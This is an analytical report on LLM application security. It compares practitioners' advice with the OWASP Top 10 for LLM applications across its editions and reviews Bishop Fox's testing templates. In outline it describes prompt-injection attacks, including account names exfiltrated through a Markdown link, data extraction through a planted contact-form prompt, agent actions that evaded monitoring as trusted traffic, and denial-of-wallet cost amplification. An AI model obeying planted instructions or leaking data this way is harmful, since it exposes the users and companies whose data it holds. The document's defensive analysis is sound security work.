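Harang disagreed with Brian D. about jailbreaks, which he said were not a security issue "unless you really squint hard". The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Harang called ethics and trustworthiness important but outside his subject. His disagreement with Ragan matters more in practice. Ragan preferred an allow list to a deny list, while Harang considered all guardrails supplementary. Harang said a company should not give a model access to data it must not leak. He also told developers to design the software that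 receives a model's output on the assumption that an attacker may control that output. For applications that fetch outside content, Harang's approach is the safer starting point because it doesn't depend on recognising a bad request.

The IBM tests suggest that established security principles carry over to LLM applications better than existing systems do. The GitHub assistant's developers had relied on a cloud system that already hosted ordinary applications, but its monitoring failed to flag the attack because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service. In IBM's other test, of a platform for building agents, the testers could run their own code in a poorly isolated environment where other users could access files from earlier sessions.

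Eykholt and colleagues therefore recommended more detailed logs of what agents do. Harang preferred not to log prompts and responses where possible, because they can contain private documents that the logging system's operators aren't allowed to read. A company that needs the logs to investigate attacks will have to restrict access to them as tightly as to the documents.

Bishop Fox's announcement of *Where AI Breaks*, the August 2026 session based on a year of testing, repeated some of Ragan's advice. The session was to cover recurring weak spots, lessons from architecture reviews and ways to build security into agents during development, "when fixing things is cheap", which is much the same reason Ragan gave for testing early. The announcement doesn't name the weak spots, so the IBM tests are better evidence that testers were still finding the kinds of flaw he described in 2024.

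## The talks beside OWASP's Top 10, and how practitioners received them

Ragan told teams in 2024 to agree on a taxonomy of threats. OWASP had first published one, its Top 10 for LLM applications, in August 2023, two months before his first webcast on the subject. Each entry describes a risk, gives examples of attacks and recommends defences. OWASP released a second edition, labelled 2025, in November 2024 and a third in August 2026. Ragan didn't mention the list in the Forgepoint interview.

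### How OWASP chose the ten risks

OWASP relied on practitioners' judgement for the first two editions of its LLM list. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when the first edition came out. Data on actual vulnerabilities didn't inform the ranking until 2026, and even then it had a minor role. Even so, *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions*, from the University of Illinois' security team, which takes its questions for developers from the list, says the ranking reflects such data.

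For the 2026 edition, Wilson's team collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 of them to assign each to a risk. A vote by practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the vote, but a quarter was enough to move an entry when the vote and the incident data disagreed widely.

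Wilson also has a commercial interest in the subject. He is an executive at Exabeam, a security company (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*).

OWASP (2026) dates the new edition 3 August on its website, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives 4 August. These are its ten entries, with the rank of each (or its closest predecessor) in the earlier editions:

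| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | 2023 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 6 | Exposure of private or secret data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | 8 | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | 5 | Compromised models, data sets or software from outside suppliers |
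| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | 3 | Harmful material in the data a model learns from |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | 4 | Uncontrolled use that runs up bills, disrupts the service or lets an attacker copy the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | 9 | False answers that people or programs act on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | none | Leaks of the system prompt, tool descriptions and other text hidden from users |
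| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | none | Flaws in the searchable index that RAG uses |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | 2 | Software that trusts a model's output without checking it |

Two risks on the 2023 list, insecure plugin design (seventh) and model theft (tenth), no longer have their own entries. Excessive agency now covers plugins with too much access, and unbounded consumption covers model copying.

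Unbounded consumption rose the most in 2026, from tenth to sixth. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a web security company, excessive agency rose the most, but it climbed only three places, from sixth to third. The rise of excessive agency reflects the spread of agents. According to NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, OWASP added little to the entry's text, so a known danger had probably become more visible in practice.

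Improper output handling fell from fifth to last, even though OWASP widened the entry. It now covers chat windows that automatically load outside content, which Noma's researchers used to extract data in ForcedLeak. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because the others had become more urgent, not because output handling had become safe.

### Where Ragan's findings fit

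The placements in this table are this report's own, because Ragan didn't sort his findings into OWASP's categories in the interview. The numbers in brackets are ranks.

| Ragan's finding or warning | 2023 category | 2026 category |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Prompt injection (1) | Prompt injection (1) |
| Salesforce account names sent out through a Markdown link | Insecure output handling (2), sensitive information disclosure (6), insecure plugin design (7) | Sensitive information disclosure (2), excessive agency (3), improper output handling (10) |
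| Remote code execution through a model's tools | Insecure plugin design (7), excessive agency (8) | Excessive agency (3) |
| API keys in the system prompt | Sensitive information disclosure (6) | Hidden context exposure (8) |
| Denial of wallet | Model denial of service (4) | Unbounded consumption (6) |
| False answers despite RAG | Overreliance (9) | Misinformation (7) |
| Changing a session identifier to read another user's chat log | Outside the list | Outside the list |
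| Outages at the model provider | Outside the list | Outside the list |
| Employees copying data to the wrong place or exposing cloud storage | Outside the list | Outside the list |

The session-identifier flaw arguably fits OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, because Infosecurity Magazine describes the list's "sensitive information disclosure" entry broadly enough to include a leaked chat log. But the cause is a missing permission check in ordinary web code, which belongs under "broken access control" in OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications. Provider outages fall more clearly outside the LLM list, because its "unbounded consumption" entry is about excessive use of an application, and a provider can fail without excessive use.

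The Salesforce attack falls under several categories because several things went wrong. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese IT forum, describes a diagram in the new edition that arranges the risks in three rings. Attacks enter through the outer ring, the middle ring makes them worse, and the centre is the final harm. Excessive agency and improper output handling are both in the middle. In Bishop Fox's test, one malicious prompt was enough to steal a whole list of accounts because a plugin had too much access and the chat window displayed links. For that client, output handling deserved far more attention than its tenth place suggests.

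Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputed the new rank of excessive agency. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs freedom to find and fix its own flaws, so restricting it would make it less capable and secure. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, argued for tight limits in the same article. If a fooled agent can reach only one record, he said, "you've turned a breach into a log entry". Hayes has the better argument for cases like the Salesforce plugin, which had far more access than its task needed.

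In July 2024, when Ragan called denial of wallet one of the most common problems his firm saw, the closest category on OWASP's list ranked fourth. Four months later, OWASP replaced that category with unbounded consumption and put the new one last. Unbounded consumption later rose, partly because it ranked higher in the incident data than in the vote, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* by Superblocks, a maker of software for building business applications. That gives Ragan some support, but the category also includes crashes and the copying of models, so its rank doesn't show how common denial of wallet is.

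Agents also reduce the number of requests an attacker has to send. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. At one cent a call, running up $3,600 an hour takes 100 calls a second, which an attacker can reach with two requests a second if each triggers 50 calls. A limit on the number of requests won't reliably catch this, so OWASP now recommends limits on spending and on the amount of text processed as well.

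OWASP and Ragan agree on API keys. OWASP gave leaked system prompts their own entry in November 2024 and has since widened it to cover everything hidden from the user. An SC Media article produced with OWASP reports that OWASP advises developers to assume attackers can discover this text and to keep credentials out of it.

OWASP covers some risks that Ragan didn't discuss in the interview, including poisoned data and compromised models from outside suppliers. He discussed the accuracy of RAG, but not whether its search index might return documents the user isn't allowed to see.

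Eric's article offers a rough check on Ragan's view that familiar security principles carry over to LLMs. Eric read the recommended defences for all ten risks and counted six that relied mainly on least privilege, permission checks outside the model, or checks on output before other software uses it. The other four depended more on controls such as tracing where models and data came from, limiting spending and verifying answers. This is one reader's count, and Eric expected a similar result before starting, but it suggests that familiar principles cover much of the list, as Ragan argued, but not all of it.

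### Why prompt injection still ranks first

Practitioners voted prompt injection the biggest risk, though it would not have made the top ten on the incident data alone. OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones appear in public databases.

This is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it, because prompt injection would also produce few incidents if attackers rarely used it. To distinguish the two explanations, OWASP would need to know how often attackers try, or how often they succeed against applications with weak defences. The defences may also be less effective than this explanation assumes. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the ones they tested, and Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If defences do explain the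 low count, limits on what a model can do after an injection succeeds probably contribute more than filters.

How incidents are recorded may also matter. Public vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in widely used products, so a successful attack on one company's private chatbot may never appear. Someone who reports a theft may know that customer records leaked but not that a planted prompt caused it. A classifier could then reasonably count the case as sensitive information disclosure.

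The ranking only partly supports Ragan's remark that companies focus on testing the interface to the model while their data leaks in more traditional ways. The vote shows that practitioners worry about prompt injection more than the recorded incidents justify, which fits his complaint about where companies put their effort. But the incidents can't show that more data is leaking elsewhere, because OWASP collected incidents related to LLMs, and an employee leaving customer files in open cloud storage would normally not be counted. And if OWASP is right about the defence effect, the effort that Ragan considered excessive has kept the number of injections down.

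The data supports his warning about false answers more directly. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. Invicti explains that a model's mistake can now lead an agent to take a wrong action, when before it might only have misled a reader. Still, a false answer is easier to notice than quiet data theft, so incident databases probably exaggerate the difference between the two.

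OWASP had another reason to keep prompt injection first: attackers have more places to put it. According to the NTT Data column, the entry has new material on instructions planted in support tickets, feedback forms and similar channels, much like the contact form in ForcedLeak.

Wilson said that in 2023 prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, an attack on databases that careful programmers can largely prevent, but that he no longer believes the two are comparable. The 2026 edition advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the rest of the system so that a fooled model can't do serious damage. This advice supports Ragan's preference for testing the whole application, but not an allow list that relies on a model to enforce it.

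### The findings templates

Ragan's most reusable contribution may be Bishop Fox's *LLM Testing Findings Templates* (2023), a set of sample write-ups he maintains with colleagues. A tester who finds a flaw picks the matching template, fills in the details and sends it to the people who need to fix the flaw. The templates also cover usability problems. Bishop Fox created the collection on GitHub on 5 November 2023, under a licence that lets anyone reuse and change it, and invited outsiders to contribute.

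Starlog's *BishopFox/llm-testing-findings* gives the most detailed description of the contents. According to Starlog, each template has sections for the flaw, how an attacker could exploit it, the evidence, the impact and the fix. In the hallucination template, the tester also records how many times they ran the prompt and the model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is. These details help a developer reproduce a mistake that the model makes only some of the time.

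Starlog calls the collection the first open attempt at a shared language for these flaws, but OWASP had named ten categories of them three months earlier. The praise also isn't independent, since Starlog's author page lists Ragan as the site's founder and credits him with 1,661 articles.

The article does include some criticism: testers have to copy the templates into their own reporting systems by hand, the text assumes considerable expertise, and nobody has added newer attacks, including injections that spread between an agent's plugins.

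In the article's sample write-up, a user gets a customer service bot to reveal the structure of a database. The suggested fixes include detecting phrases meant to override the bot's instructions, which is close to the deny lists that Ragan criticised in 2024. They leave out the more reliable fix, which is to remove the bot's access to the database.

As of November 2024, 65 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked) the collection and 12 had forked (copied) it. Bishop Fox had last changed the files on 14 February 2024, so the templates predated the interview with Shih.

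### Interest and influence

There is decent evidence that people in the field wanted to hear from Ragan. Podcast hosts interviewed him, conferences had him speak, and Dark Reading put him on a panel. wearetyomsmnv's *Awesome LLMSecOps*, a curated list of LLM security resources, included the templates. But invitations, links and GitHub stars show only that someone expected the material to be useful, and a fork doesn't show that anyone used a template in a real report.

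There is much less evidence that Ragan's talks were influential. The written accounts come mainly from Bishop Fox, its investor Forgepoint and the hosts who invited him, and none of these is an independent review. Listeners may well have discussed the talks elsewhere, or changed how they test without writing about it.

Ragan's themes do appear in his own firm's work. Bishop Fox's *AI LLM Testing DataSheet* lists faulty permission checks, unsafe use of tools, exposed cloud storage and denial of wallet among the problems its testers look for. Ragan may have contributed to that list, or he may have been describing what his colleagues already did.

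The overlap with OWASP's list also doesn't show that Ragan influenced it. OWASP published the first edition before his first known talk on LLMs, and that edition already included prompt injection, insecure plugins and excessive agency, so he may have learned from the list. Later editions drew on hundreds of other practitioners, many of whom would have seen similar problems.

OWASP's own reach is far easier to document. OWASP (2026) announced in September that its 2026 list had passed 10,000 downloads in 48 hours. The University of Illinois uses an earlier edition in its code reviews. But there was still room for practical guidance on testing. In OWASP's *Proposal* (2026), a GitHub user pointed out in July that OWASP's guide to testing web applications had no chapter on LLMs, and suggested writing one based on the Top 10.
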